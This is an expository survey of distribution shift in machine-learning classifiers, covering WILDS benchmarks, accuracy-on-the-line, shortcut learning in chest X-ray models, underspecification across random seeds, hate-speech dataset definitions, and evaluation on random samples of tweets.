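One of the datasets has about 203,000 photographs from 323 camera traps, which take a picture when an animal passes. The task is to identify which of 182 species appears in photographs from cameras that supplied no training images. Lighting, background, vegetation and the frequency of each species vary between cameras, so covariate and prevalence shift occur together. Koh and colleagues score the classifier by macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each species and averages the results over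 species, so that rare animals count as much as common ones. The score was 47.0 on cameras from the training set and 31.0 on new cameras.

Another dataset, Camelyon17, contains images of small patches of lymph node tissue from five hospitals. Half of the patches contain tumour. A classifier was 93.2% accurate on patches from the hospitals in its training data, but 70.3% accurate on patches from a new hospital. Random guessing would get 50%, so the classifier lost more than half of its advantage over guessing.

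These gaps depend on what the new score is compared with. Koh and colleagues give the example of a program that finds heads of wheat in photographs. It will do worse in a region where wheat grows more densely, even if it is trained on photographs from there. They would therefore prefer to train a second model partly on data from the new source and test both models on that source, but this takes many new labels. In the camera-trap data, the new cameras were chosen at random, so the two groups should be about equally hard. Camelyon17 has only one test hospital, and some of its 22.9-point gap could be because that hospital's slides are harder to classify. The largest gap in WILDS, from 92.2% to 56.0% on toxic online comments, compares the average over all comments with the worst result for any demographic group that comments mention. This is better evidence of uneven accuracy within one source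 than of a loss on new data.

Koh and colleagues also tried three training methods intended to reduce such losses, but they mostly did no better than ordinary training. One, CORAL, makes the model's internal features similar across hospitals, much like the methods that shrink the divergence in Ben-David's bound. It scored 59.5% at the new hospital, compared with 70.3% for ordinary training, though results varied a lot between training runs. The main exception was the comment data, where giving more weight to the worst group raised its accuracy from 56% to 70%.

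WILDS can't show how much a typical shift lowers accuracy, because its makers chose datasets with large drops. They rejected several real shifts that did little harm, including driving scenes from different places and product reviews from different categories and years. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) instead measures the drop in accuracy for each of 14 shifts and uses it to classify the shift as harmful or benign. The shifts include a new hospital, a different US state and the economic upheaval after Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008.

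### Accuracy on the line

The regular pattern in the ImageNet results turned out to be common. For *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and scored each on data from the training source and on shifted data. When they plotted one score against the other, the points lay almost exactly on a straight line for many shifts.

The line is straightest when accuracy is plotted on a probit scale. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a gain from 98% to 99% halves the errors, while a gain from 50% to 51% barely changes them. Miller and colleagues therefore plot $\Phi^{-1}(acc)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. On this scale, the drops in the ImageNet table are 0.36 for PNASNet, 0.31 for AlexNet and 0.32 for Fisher vectors, so three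 very different models moved by similar amounts. The same drop is smaller in percentage points when accuracy is near 100%. For example, a drop of 0.35 would take a model from 99% to 97.6%, which is only 1.4 points but more than doubles its errors.

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how such a line could arise. Suppose each image has a difficulty, and difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Each classifier has a skill $s$, and it is right about an image of difficulty $\tau$ with probability $\Phi(s - \tau)$. Its accuracy on the whole test set is then

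$$acc = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + 1}}\right)$$

The probit of a classifier's accuracy is a linear function of its skill for any test set, so the probits for two test sets are linear functions of each other. The paper presents this as an illustration, not as the true explanation. The argument depends mainly on the assumption that the same images are hard for every classifier.

In Miller's tests, a straight line accounted for 99.6% of the variation among 219 models on the new ImageNet set and 98.4% among 162 models on satellite images from later years. For the camera traps, it accounted for 88% among models pretrained on ImageNet, but only 54% among models trained from scratch. In the tests that varied the training, more examples from the old source, longer training and different settings moved a model along the line but not off it. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution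 Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports that the relationship also holds for nine recent models for tables of data, which developers pretrain on many tables before applying them to a new one.

Where models' scores on the new data follow a line when plotted against their ordinary test scores, developers can choose the model with the best ordinary test score and expect it to be among the best on the new data too. They still don't know how well it will score, because the slope and height of the line differ from one shift in the data to another. Fitting the line normally takes labelled data from the new source, although researchers have found that agreement between models often follows a similar line and can be measured without labels.

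The line also gives a way to tell whether a model is robust or merely good. Taori and colleagues define the effective robustness of a model $f$ as

$$\rho(f) = acc_{new}(f) - \beta(acc_{old}(f))$$

where $\beta$ is the accuracy on new data that the line predicts from the old accuracy. By the ImageNet formula above, a model with 80% on the old test set should get 68.6% on the new one. If it gets 71%, its effective robustness is 2.4 points.

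Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models, 86 of them built or trained specifically to be robust. On natural shifts, most of these techniques didn't lift models above the line, which is the accuracy expected from their score on the original test. Training on larger and more varied data sometimes did, but only slightly. The best cases on the new ImageNet set and similar ones were about 1 to 2 points above the line, and one network trained on 300 million images was 0.2 points below it. Image-text models, which learn from still more varied data, are the obvious candidates for a larger gain. A technique can also lift models above the line while making them less accurate on the shifted data. Training networks to resist tiny malicious changes to an image put them 6.7 points above the line on neighbouring video frames, but it lowered their accuracy on those frames by an average of 8.5 points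 because it reduced their ordinary accuracy so much.

### When better scores mean worse results

The Camelyon17 hospital data don't fit the pattern. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals ranged from about 50% to 95% at the new one, so the ordinary test was almost useless for predicting which model would work there. Averaging each model over ten training runs didn't remove the spread. Heavy random changes to the training images reduced it but didn't eliminate it.

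*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) reports real datasets on which models with better in-distribution scores did worse out of distribution. It points out that many robustness studies pick models by their in-distribution score, so they would miss the models that do best on shifted data.

In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) identify one set of conditions under which this happens: some training labels are wrong, the model fits them all anyway, and the inputs contain many features irrelevant to the correct label. Suppose the abuse filter adds up weighted features of a post and flags the post if the total is above zero. To reproduce a wrong label, it has to rely on something peculiar to that post, so training gives small weights to many irrelevant features. Their effects largely cancel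 out on posts from the same source as the training data, but on another platform many of these features may change together, and their effects can then add up.

Their theorem makes this precise for linear classifiers. In a simplified case, the filter gives a weight of size $w$ to each of $k$ irrelevant features. The shift changes each feature independently, by an average of $\gamma$ in the direction that lowers the total, with a spread of $\sigma$. An abusive post that the filter used to flag with a total of $C$ now loses $kw\gamma$ on average. If that is more than $C$, the probability that the filter misses the post is at least

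$$1 - \exp\!\left(-\frac{(kw\gamma - C)^2}{2k\sigma^2w^2}\right)$$

Take $w = 0.02$, $\gamma = 0.1$, $\sigma = 1$ and $C = 1$. With 100 irrelevant features, the average loss is only 0.2 and the filter will almost certainly still flag the post. With 1,000, the average loss is 2 and the filter has at least a 71% chance of missing the post. With 2,000, that chance rises to at least 99.6%.

This also explains why more training data can lower a filter's score on a new source while raising its score on the old one. If 10% of labels are wrong, a larger training set contains more wrong labels, and the filter uses more irrelevant features to memorise them. It also gets better at using the relevant features.

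Sanyal and colleagues tested this on satellite images in which the region of the world was a shortcut for the label. They corrupted the training labels with a probability of 50% and trained more than 400 models. Among models that fitted the corrupted labels perfectly, those with higher accuracy on the old source tended to have lower accuracy on the new one. The correlation was positive when the labels were clean. It was also positive, but weaker, when training stopped before the models had memorised the errors.

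A noise rate of 50% is extreme, and the researchers had built in the shortcut. ImageNet also contains wrong labels, yet its models still follow a nearly perfect line, so less noise evidently doesn't always break it. Niche tasks are more at risk than ImageNet because their labels often contradict each other, their training sets are small enough for a large network to memorise, and few people have data from a second source that would reveal the problem. Stopping training early is an easy precaution.

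### Vulnerable code and its repairs

In *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* (October 2026), Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens applied the same design to detecting security flaws in code, a specialised and safety-relevant task. They collected 8,065 pairs of C and C++ functions. One function in each pair has a security flaw, such as writing beyond the end of a block of memory, and the other is the same function after its programmers fixed it. The two are nearly identical, so a classifier can't succeed by recognising a project's style or the code's length.

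CodeBERT, a language model for code, was trained to label each function as vulnerable or repaired, then tested on 845 held-out pairs of functions. Some pairs came from the same source as the training data. Each of the others involved either a new type of repair, a new software project, or a flaw that became public in 2024, later than those in the training data. The last column gives the share of pairs in which the classifier labelled both functions correctly.

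| Test pairs | Approximate number | Both functions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Same source as training | 398 | 39.5% |
| New type of repair | 178 | 22.5% |
| Later flaws | 121 | 19.8% |
| New projects | 148 | 18.9% |

Because the groups are small, each figure for shifted data is uncertain by 6 or 7 points. The fall from 39.5% is much too large to be due to chance, but the ranking of the three shifts could be.

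Figures from Ievtushenko and colleagues suggest that under shift the classifier gives a flawed function and its repair the same label in most pairs. On new projects, it labelled 51.7% of single functions correctly and got both functions right in 18.9% of pairs. It must therefore have got exactly one right in about 66% of pairs, which means that it gave both functions the same label. For the later flaws, the same calculation gives 75%. Ievtushenko and colleagues instead infer that the classifier systematically misjudges repairs, since independent coin tosses would get both functions right in 25% of pairs. For a programmer who wants to know whether a repair worked, giving both functions the same label is just as serious a failure.

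Using a larger model helped only slightly. The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder, a language model with 7 billion weights, and it labelled 62.7% of all the test functions correctly, compared with 61.4% for CodeBERT. The size of the shift didn't predict the loss of accuracy either. The later flaws were the furthest from the training data by the study's measure, but accuracy on them was 57.4%, higher than on new projects.

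The test is harder than scanning a typical program because it contains no ordinary code that never had a flaw. But it is easier for long functions, because the classifier received only the changed lines and up to eight lines around them. A real scanner wouldn't have those lines picked out for it.

### From a measured drop to its cause

Re-running a benchmark shows how much performance drops, but rarely why, because several things change at once. The stain on the tissue, the imaging equipment and the patients may all differ between two hospitals. Koh and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes such drops mainly to the stain, but the drop from 93.2% to 70.3% fits the other explanations equally well.

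Recent medical tests have the same difficulty. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) compares two networks that look for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. The network that did better on X-rays from the original source did worse on X-rays from another source. The image areas that influenced its answers were concentrated in the upper right lung, both in correct answers and in false alarms. The paper suggests that the network had learned where the condition tends to appear in the original data. That is plausible, but a reversal between two networks on one condition can't establish it.

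An alternative is to change the images artificially, so that only one thing differs. The results depend heavily on how realistic the change is. Taori and colleagues found that robustness to artificial noise, blur or weather effects is at best a weak predictor of robustness to natural shifts. In mammography, *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) found that performance barely fell when conventional artificial tests were used to mimic a change of scanner, but fell substantially on images from real scanners. Simulating how an image would look under a different scanner worked better, correctly predicting whether performance would rise or fall in 96% of combinations of model and scanner, but it underestimated the size of the change.

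## Experiments that find out why a classifier fails

Researchers can investigate why accuracy drops by changing one thing at a time, such as a mark on an X-ray or the mix of patients in the training data, and checking whether the classifier's answers change. They often find that the classifier learned something other than what its builders intended, and that the ordinary held-out test could not have revealed this.

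### How a classifier learns a shortcut

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues train a small network to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does very well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than guessing when the shapes can be anywhere, because it had learned to classify by position instead of shape.

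They explain this by narrowing down the rules that a network could learn. Most rules don't fit the training pictures. For example, calling every picture with a white pixel a star fails because moons are white too. Some rules fit the training pictures but fail on held-out ones, which is ordinary overfitting. At least three rules fit both sets. The network could go by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. The last two fit the pictures as well as shape does, though people expect the network to use shape. Only a test set that separates shape from position and size can show which rule the network learned.

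The network's design and training influence which rule it learns. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere in a picture, could not have learned the position rule. They also point out that, with the usual training penalty, a network tends to stop learning once it has found one simple cue that works. More data rarely helps if it contains the same cue. A network trained on a million more photographs of cows on grass could still recognise cows by the grass.

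A shortcut can even be the best rule for the training data. Suppose half of the X-rays in a collection show a disease. A mark left by the scanner agrees with the label in 95% of the images, and the real sign of the disease, a shadow on the lung, agrees with it in 85%. A model that relies on the mark gets 95% of the held-out images right and one that relies on the shadow gets 85%, so developers who choose by held-out score will pick the first. At a hospital where the mark appears at random, that model's accuracy drops to 50%, while the other model's stays at 85%.

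If the two cues err independently, a model that uses both does no better at the training hospital than one that uses only the mark. When the mark points to disease and the shadow doesn't, the mark gives odds of 19 to 1 for disease and the shadow gives odds of about 5.7 to 1 against it, so the probability of disease is 77%. The most accurate model there therefore always agrees with the mark. At the new hospital, the mark is right in only 15% of these conflicts.

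### Pneumonia and the hospital an X-ray came from

In an early medical demonstration, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share labelled as showing pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

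A network trained on NIH images to detect pneumonia had an AUROC of 0.750 on new NIH images and 0.695 on images from Mount Sinai. One trained on Mount Sinai images scored 0.802 on new images from there and 0.717 on NIH images. Both also scored slightly lower on images from Indiana than on new images from the institution where they were trained, but the Indiana data contain only 39 cases of pneumonia, too few to rule out chance.

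Zech and colleagues also trained a network on both hospitals together. Tested on each hospital separately, it scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH, about the same as the two networks trained on single hospitals. It scored 0.815 in Indiana and 0.931 on a pooled test set from the two training hospitals. In the pooled set, the two X-rays in a pair that AUROC compares often come from different hospitals, and recognising the hospital is enough to rank most of these pairs correctly. A program that ranked X-rays only by their hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861 on the pooled set.

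Zech and colleagues trained a network to recognise which hospital an image came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from the NIH and Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right, but the network could also identify the hospital from most regions of an image taken alone.

To test whether a pneumonia network would use this, they built five training sets of 20,000 patients each, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals varied.

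| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUROC, both hospitals pooled | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more the hospitals' pneumonia rates differed, the better the network did on pooled data from them, which is good evidence that it used the hospital as a cue. The evidence that it also became worse elsewhere is weaker, because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases. The 95% confidence intervals for the lowest and highest Indiana scores overlap (0.55 to 0.73 and 0.65 to 0.82). In the most unequal sets, nearly all the pneumonia cases also come from one hospital, which may itself make the network do worse at a third hospital.

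The hospital is arguably a valid cue. If a third of X-rays at Mount Sinai show pneumonia and about one in a hundred at the NIH do, the same faint shadow is more likely to be pneumonia at Mount Sinai. Saerens and colleagues' correction for a new prevalence would also raise the probability there. So a network that takes the hospital into account may give more accurate probabilities at both.

Differences in prevalence between hospitals are real, but they don't help a doctor decide which of two patients at the same hospital is ill, and pooling the data barely changed the scores within each hospital. What the network learns about prevalence is also useless at a hospital that supplied no training data, and goes out of date when the prevalence changes. It seems better to train the network to recognise the disease and to correct for prevalence separately, so that someone can update the correction.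 Part of the measured difference in prevalence also came from the labelling, because Zech and colleagues' program counted a Mount Sinai X-ray as positive even if the radiologist only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

Training and using a network at a single hospital doesn't avoid the problem. At Mount Sinai, 41.1% of portable X-rays from the wards showed pneumonia, compared with 32.8% of those from the emergency department, and a network could tell the two sources apart perfectly. The wards and the emergency department used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. The researchers only noticed this when they inspected the images by hand. A new scanner or a change in where the hospital treats its patients could suddenly break the link between these image differences and pneumonia.

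### Swapping marks on COVID-19 X-rays

In 2020, many researchers trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays and reported high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) pointed out in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* that the data were often a worst case for shortcuts, because all the positive images came from one source and all the negative ones from another. A network could therefore label every image correctly just by telling the sources apart.

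DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt such a dataset from 408 positive X-rays, which others had collected from scientific articles and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. They trained networks like the published ones on these images and tested them on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. The networks did well on held-out images from the original sources but lost half their predictive performance on the Spanish ones. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did badly on the first dataset, even though the Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region.

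Two other explanations did not account for the loss. Simpler models, which might have been less prone to picking up irrelevant details, lost as much as the large network. The positive cases also differed between the two datasets. The articles probably showed patients with visible lung damage, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests. But the loss remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it.

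To find the cues, the researchers mapped which parts of an image influenced the answer most. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they often highlighted the patient's shoulders and the letters that mark left and right. The edges of the image also influenced the answer. Maps like these only suggest a cause, so the researchers edited the images to test it. When they swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the network's odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image and rose by a factor of about a million for the negative one. They also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size for comparison. None of these swaps lowered the positive image's odds as much, and only about four raised the negative image's odds as much. In another test, moving the shoulders to the top of a negative image, where they tend to be in positive images,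 raised its odds about 700-fold.

Testing at another hospital doesn't expose every shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could also recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, in images from new hospitals. If more men than women have COVID-19 at both hospitals, a network that uses sex as a cue will keep part of its score. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of the disease. The evidence for this is less direct than the evidence for the role of the markers. Half of the performance didn't carry over to new hospitals, and some of the rest could have come from shortcuts, but the experiments don't show how much did.

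If all the images of sick patients come from one source and all the images of healthy patients from another, making the two sources look alike to a network would also remove everything that distinguishes sick patients from healthy ones. Removing a cue can work when it is only partly linked to the label. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes a pneumonia classifier trained to ignore the direction of the X-ray beam. It did better than a standard classifier on another hospital's images, which suggests that the beam's direction was one reason classifiers usually do worse on images from a new hospital.

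Editing an image can prove that a particular network relies on a particular mark, but it can't show how many other networks have the same fault. That seems to depend heavily on who assembled the data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks that respond only to an image's sharpness or only to its contrast. If such a network can tell positive from negative X-rays, the dataset contains that shortcut. COVIDx, a widely available dataset assembled by computer scientists, contained both shortcuts. Three datasets curated by medical professionals contained neither, though they could still contain others, such as the markers.

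Some shortcuts come from medical care itself and may therefore appear at every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, so a network can learn to look for the drain. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports that performance fell on two large X-ray datasets after the researchers excluded images with drains. Part of the drop may have occurred because patients without a drain may have smaller collapses, which are harder to see. Either way, patients without a drain are the ones a warning would help. Developers still have to look for such cues themselves. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (March 2025) offers a free tool for checking X-ray collections before training. It names shortcut learning as a major reason a review one year into the pandemic found so few clinically viable models.

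### Equal scores, different classifiers

In the example with the scanner mark, the shortcut predicts the training labels better than the real sign does, so every well-trained model should learn it. If the mark and the shadow each agreed with the label in 95% of the training images, a model that uses the mark and a model that uses the shadow would get the same held-out score, and which one the developers end up with may depend on chance. At the hospital where the mark is random, the model that uses the mark would score 50% and the other 95%.

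In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. They tested for this by training the same network repeatedly and changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples.

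Researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet. Accuracy on the ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of those images, it averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, so differences of 5 points between copies were common. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary images did not usefully predict how it would compare with the others on the pixelated ones. Pretraining on 300 million images raised accuracy on pixelated images to 55.5% and reduced the standard deviation to 0.8 points, which was still about nine times as large as on ordinary images.

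Accuracy varied much less between seeds on natural photographs. On ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of objects in varied positions and settings, it averaged 25.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. For a network that recognises everyday objects, changing the seed affects accuracy far less than switching from one set of photographs to the other, which lowers it by 50 points. The pixelated images are an extreme test, and results on artificial changes are a poor guide to results on natural ones.

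D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, then tested them on four types of camera from the training data and a fifth that was new. AUROC varied more between copies on the new camera than on the ordinary test set, a difference unlikely to be due to chance ($p = 0.007$), although only 287 images came from that camera. Two copies gave probabilities that were almost equally well calibrated on all the familiar cameras but very differently calibrated on the new one, and a clinic using that camera could not have predicted this from the ordinary test.

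The seed can also determine how strongly a model relies on a shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT, an older language model, with different seeds to rate how similar two sentences are. On the standard test, every version's ratings had a correlation with human ratings of 0.87 to 0.90. The researchers then measured how much more similar each version rated "a doctor is walking" to a sentence about a woman than to one about a man, and repeated this for many professions. The correlation between this difference and the real share of women in each profession was 0.3 for some versions and 0.7 for others.

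If the shortcut is the best rule for the training data, developers need different data or a training method that blocks the shortcut. If the shortcut and the intended rule fit the training data equally well, developers can train several copies of the model and keep the one that does best on a small labelled sample from the new source, without lowering the ordinary score. This won't always be enough, since random variation in training did not explain the wide differences between models on the tumour slides in WILDS.

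### When labels and definition disagree

Even a classifier that learns its training labels perfectly will fail if those labels don't follow the definition that its users have in mind. Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens (2024), in *DefVerify*, propose a way to check this for hate speech in three steps:

1. Break the dataset's published definition into parts: which groups it protects, whether dominant groups such as men or white people count as targets, how a post has to refer to the group (by name, slur or stereotype, for example), and what it might lead to, such as violence or discrimination.
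2. Train a model on the dataset and test it on simple sentences that each represent some of these parts. They used HateCheck, a set of 2,968 short test sentences, and added labels and further examples. Because the sentences are so clear, they expected at least 80% accuracy on anything that the definition covers.
3. Where the model fails, search the training data for related words and see how often they occur and how people labelled them.

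They applied this to six widely used English datasets. Most of the models failed on aspects of hate speech included in their dataset's definition. For instance, the Measuring Hate Speech corpus defines hate speech to include attacks on dominant groups, but models trained on the corpus missed attacks on men. Of the 528 training comments that mention men, annotators had labelled 120 as hateful. The labels were also inconsistent. One comment that called men trash was labelled hateful, but two others that did the same were not.

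Models trained on the Dynamically Generated Hate Speech Dataset made the opposite error by flagging sentences about white people, even though the dataset excludes dominant groups. About two thirds of the training comments containing the word "white" were labelled hateful, many because they claimed that white people are superior. The models may have learned a shortcut, treating the word itself as a sign of hate.

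A keyword search can't prove such explanations, and Khurana and colleagues present it as a starting point. The short, simple test sentences also differ from real posts, so some failures may come from the change in style. Other failures came from the choice of classes. Three of the datasets have a separate class for offensive or abusive posts that aren't hate speech, and accuracy rose for most parts of the definition when the researchers left that class out of training. To show that the labels are the cause, someone would have to correct them, retrain the model and see whether the failures disappear.

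Even so, testing on another dataset can reveal faults that a held-out set hides, because the same people labelled the held-out posts and the training posts under the same instructions. The results also suggest that published definitions are a poor basis for choosing a dataset, since models did not do better on another dataset just because its definition resembled that of their training data. Labellers may also follow rules that the definition doesn't mention, which matters even more for language models that receive only the definition.

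### When the model underneath changes

Some safety filters are small classifiers built on top of a language model. The language model turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and the classifier learns to separate toxic texts from harmless ones by their embeddings. If the developers update the language model, the same text gets a different embedding, though its correct label is unchanged.

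*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (March 2026) reports that tiny changes in embeddings can make a toxicity classifier fail. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues took 10,000 online comments, half of them toxic, and computed embeddings with two Qwen language models, scaling each embedding to length 1. They trained a logistic regression on the embeddings, then added random noise to the test embeddings to imitate an update to the embedding model. At a noise level of 0.02, which they describe as a turn of about one degree, AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.50, no better than guessing. The classifier's mean confidence fell by only 14%, from 0.85 to 0.73, and it was more than 80% confident in 72% of its errors.

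However, the change was far larger than one degree. By the formula for their main test, 0.02 is the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate, and an embedding from the smaller model has 896 coordinates. The total length of the noise is therefore about

$$0.02 \times \sqrt{896} \approx 0.6$$

The embedding has length 1, and random noise is almost at right angles to it, so the noise turns the embedding by about 31 degrees. It is much less surprising that a classifier fails after such a large change. The study's results suggest that smaller changes do little harm, since AUROC fell by less than 5% at noise levels below 0.01, where the embedding turns by less than about 17 degrees.

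The figure of one degree does fit a different test, in which the researchers added the same vector, of length 0.02, to every embedding. They report that AUROC also fell to about 0.5 in that test when the vector was longer. This is hard to explain, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, and adding the same vector to every embedding shifts all the scores by nearly the same amount, so their order should hardly change.

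The paper also concludes that instruction tuning, which trains a language model to follow instructions, makes toxic text harder to detect. But the tuned model has 4 billion weights and the untuned one has 0.6 billion, so the difference may come from size or something else. The paper also doesn't test any real update, and it lists the size of real changes as unknown.

Their explanation for the high confidence is more convincing. Logistic regression is confident when a text's score is far from zero in either direction. Random noise can change a score's sign, which makes the answer wrong, but it doesn't systematically move scores closer to zero. Average confidence can stay high while accuracy drops sharply, so a team that monitors only confidence could miss the failure.

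Sahoo and colleagues recommend retraining the classifier after every update of the language model. Developers can check whether this is necessary by running their old labelled test comments through the new model. This should take little effort because, unlike most shifts, one caused by a model update can be detected without new labels.

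## Tests on random samples of real online posts

If 0.7% of posts are hateful, someone would have to label about 143,000 random posts to find 1,000 hateful ones. Academic researchers therefore usually build datasets by searching for slurs or contentious topics, which makes hate far more common in their data than in ordinary traffic. The hateful posts they find also tend to contain the search terms, so a test on them can't measure how much hate a classifier misses when those terms are absent. The harmless posts often contain the terms too, which makes them harder to tell from hate than typical harmless posts.

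In a random sample, every post has the same chance of selection, so a classifier's error rates on the sample estimate its error rates on all posts from that source.

### A day of Twitter

Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HATEDAY*, started with all the tweets posted in 24 hours around 21 September 2022, about 375 million. They excluded retweets and randomly sampled 20,000 tweets in each of eight languages. They also sampled 20,000 from each of four countries where people mostly tweet in English (India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States), for a total of 240,000.

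Three annotators labelled each tweet, and the majority label was final. A tweet was hateful if it attacked or threatened people for a characteristic such as race, religion, gender or politics. It was offensive if it contained insults or swearing without such a target, and otherwise neutral. All three annotators agreed on 93.4% of tweets, but high agreement is expected when most tweets are plainly harmless.

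On average, 0.7% of tweets were hateful, ranging from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. The 720,000 labels yielded roughly 1,700 hateful tweets, only 31 of them from Kenya.

Tonneau and colleagues then tested publicly available classifiers, including Perspective API, a widely used service that scores how toxic a text is. Mean average precision across all models, languages and countries was 9.4% on the random samples, compared with 40% on academic datasets and 87.2% on HateCheck, the collection of short test sentences that Khurana and colleagues also used. The best classifier for each language or country did not have both precision and recall above 50% at any single threshold.

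The table gives average precision on the random tweets. The "best open classifier" is the best of up to five that anyone can download for that language, and the last two columns give scores for language models that received only a prompt.

| Language | Perspective API | Best open classifier | Llama 3.1 8B | Aya 23 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 37.7% | 16.0% | 7.3% | 5.3% |
| Spanish | 34.1% | 11.6% | 7.2% | 7.6% |
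| German | 18.8% | 19.3% | 5.8% | 5.9% |
| Portuguese | 14.5% | 3.1% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Indonesian | 11.1% | 3.5% | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| Arabic | 10.2% | 5.8% | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| English | 10.1% | 9.0% | 4.6% | 3.5% |
| Turkish | 6.5% | 1.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% |

### How much of the fall comes from prevalence

Average precision falls when hateful posts become rarer, even if the classifier separates them from harmless posts as well as before, so the fall from 40% to 9.4% doesn't by itself show that classifiers can't cope with real posts. A random ranking has an average precision about equal to the prevalence of hateful posts, which makes 9.4% on HateDay about 13 times the chance level. If two thirds of the sentences in a functional test are hateful, a random ranking scores about 67%, and a score of 87.2% is only about 1.3 times the chance level.

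If recall and the false-positive rate stay the same, the precision formula from the theory section gives a large drop in precision when the share of hateful posts falls from 20% to 0.7%. At a given threshold, a precision of 40% falls to 1.8%, and a precision of 90% falls to 20%.

Average precision combines many thresholds, so its value depends on how the scores are distributed. This example assumes that the scores of hateful posts and of all other posts follow two bell curves of equal width, and that the classifier has an average precision of 40% on the academic data. Its average precision on HateDay would then be about 2% if 20% of the academic posts are hateful, about 6% if 10% are, and about 12% if 5% are.

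The measured 9.4% lies within this range, so prevalence alone could explain the entire fall. If at least 10% of the academic posts are hateful, the classifiers would have separated hate from other posts better on the random tweets than on the academic data. Better separation is plausible because most random tweets contain nothing that resembles abuse. This is a rough estimate, since 40% and 9.4% are averages over very different classifiers and languages.

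The averages also hide large differences. Perspective's score barely dropped between French academic data (40.1%) and French tweets (37.7%), while the open classifier for Indonesian fell from 90.2% to 3.5%. The Indonesian classifier's first score may be so high because the academic data includes posts it was trained on.

The best way to reduce false alarms depends on their cause. If the main problem is that the posts a classifier is meant to find are rare, adapting it to the way people write on Twitter will help little unless doing so also greatly reduces the false-positive rate.

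### The posts that classifiers get wrong

Many of the false alarms are offensive posts, which are 2.5 times as common as hateful ones in French and 19 times as common in Portuguese. At the Portuguese ratio, a classifier that catches 80% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 5% of offensive ones would flag more offensive posts than hateful ones. On average across the samples, 32.3% of the best classifier's 50 highest-scoring tweets were offensive.

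Some neutral tweets also got high scores. Many mentioned someone else's hate speech without endorsing it. Others were replies that may have been hateful, but the text alone was not enough to tell. Lin and colleagues describe this as a problem of missing variables, which a better model would not solve using the same text.

Attacks on political groups were overrepresented among the hateful tweets that classifiers missed in 10 of the 12 samples. Attacks based on gender were overrepresented in 7. Political hate made up as much as 66% of all hate in German, but academic datasets cover it much less. Tonneau and colleagues found that the best classifier did better in samples where the targets of real hate more closely matched those covered by academic datasets, with a correlation of 0.76. The number of labelled academic posts had no significant correlation with performance. English has about 590,000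 and French only 18,000, yet the French results were far better.

This suggests that collecting the right examples matters more than collecting many. However, the correlation is based on 12 samples, and Perspective, whose training data may differ from the academic datasets, was the best classifier on 10 of them.

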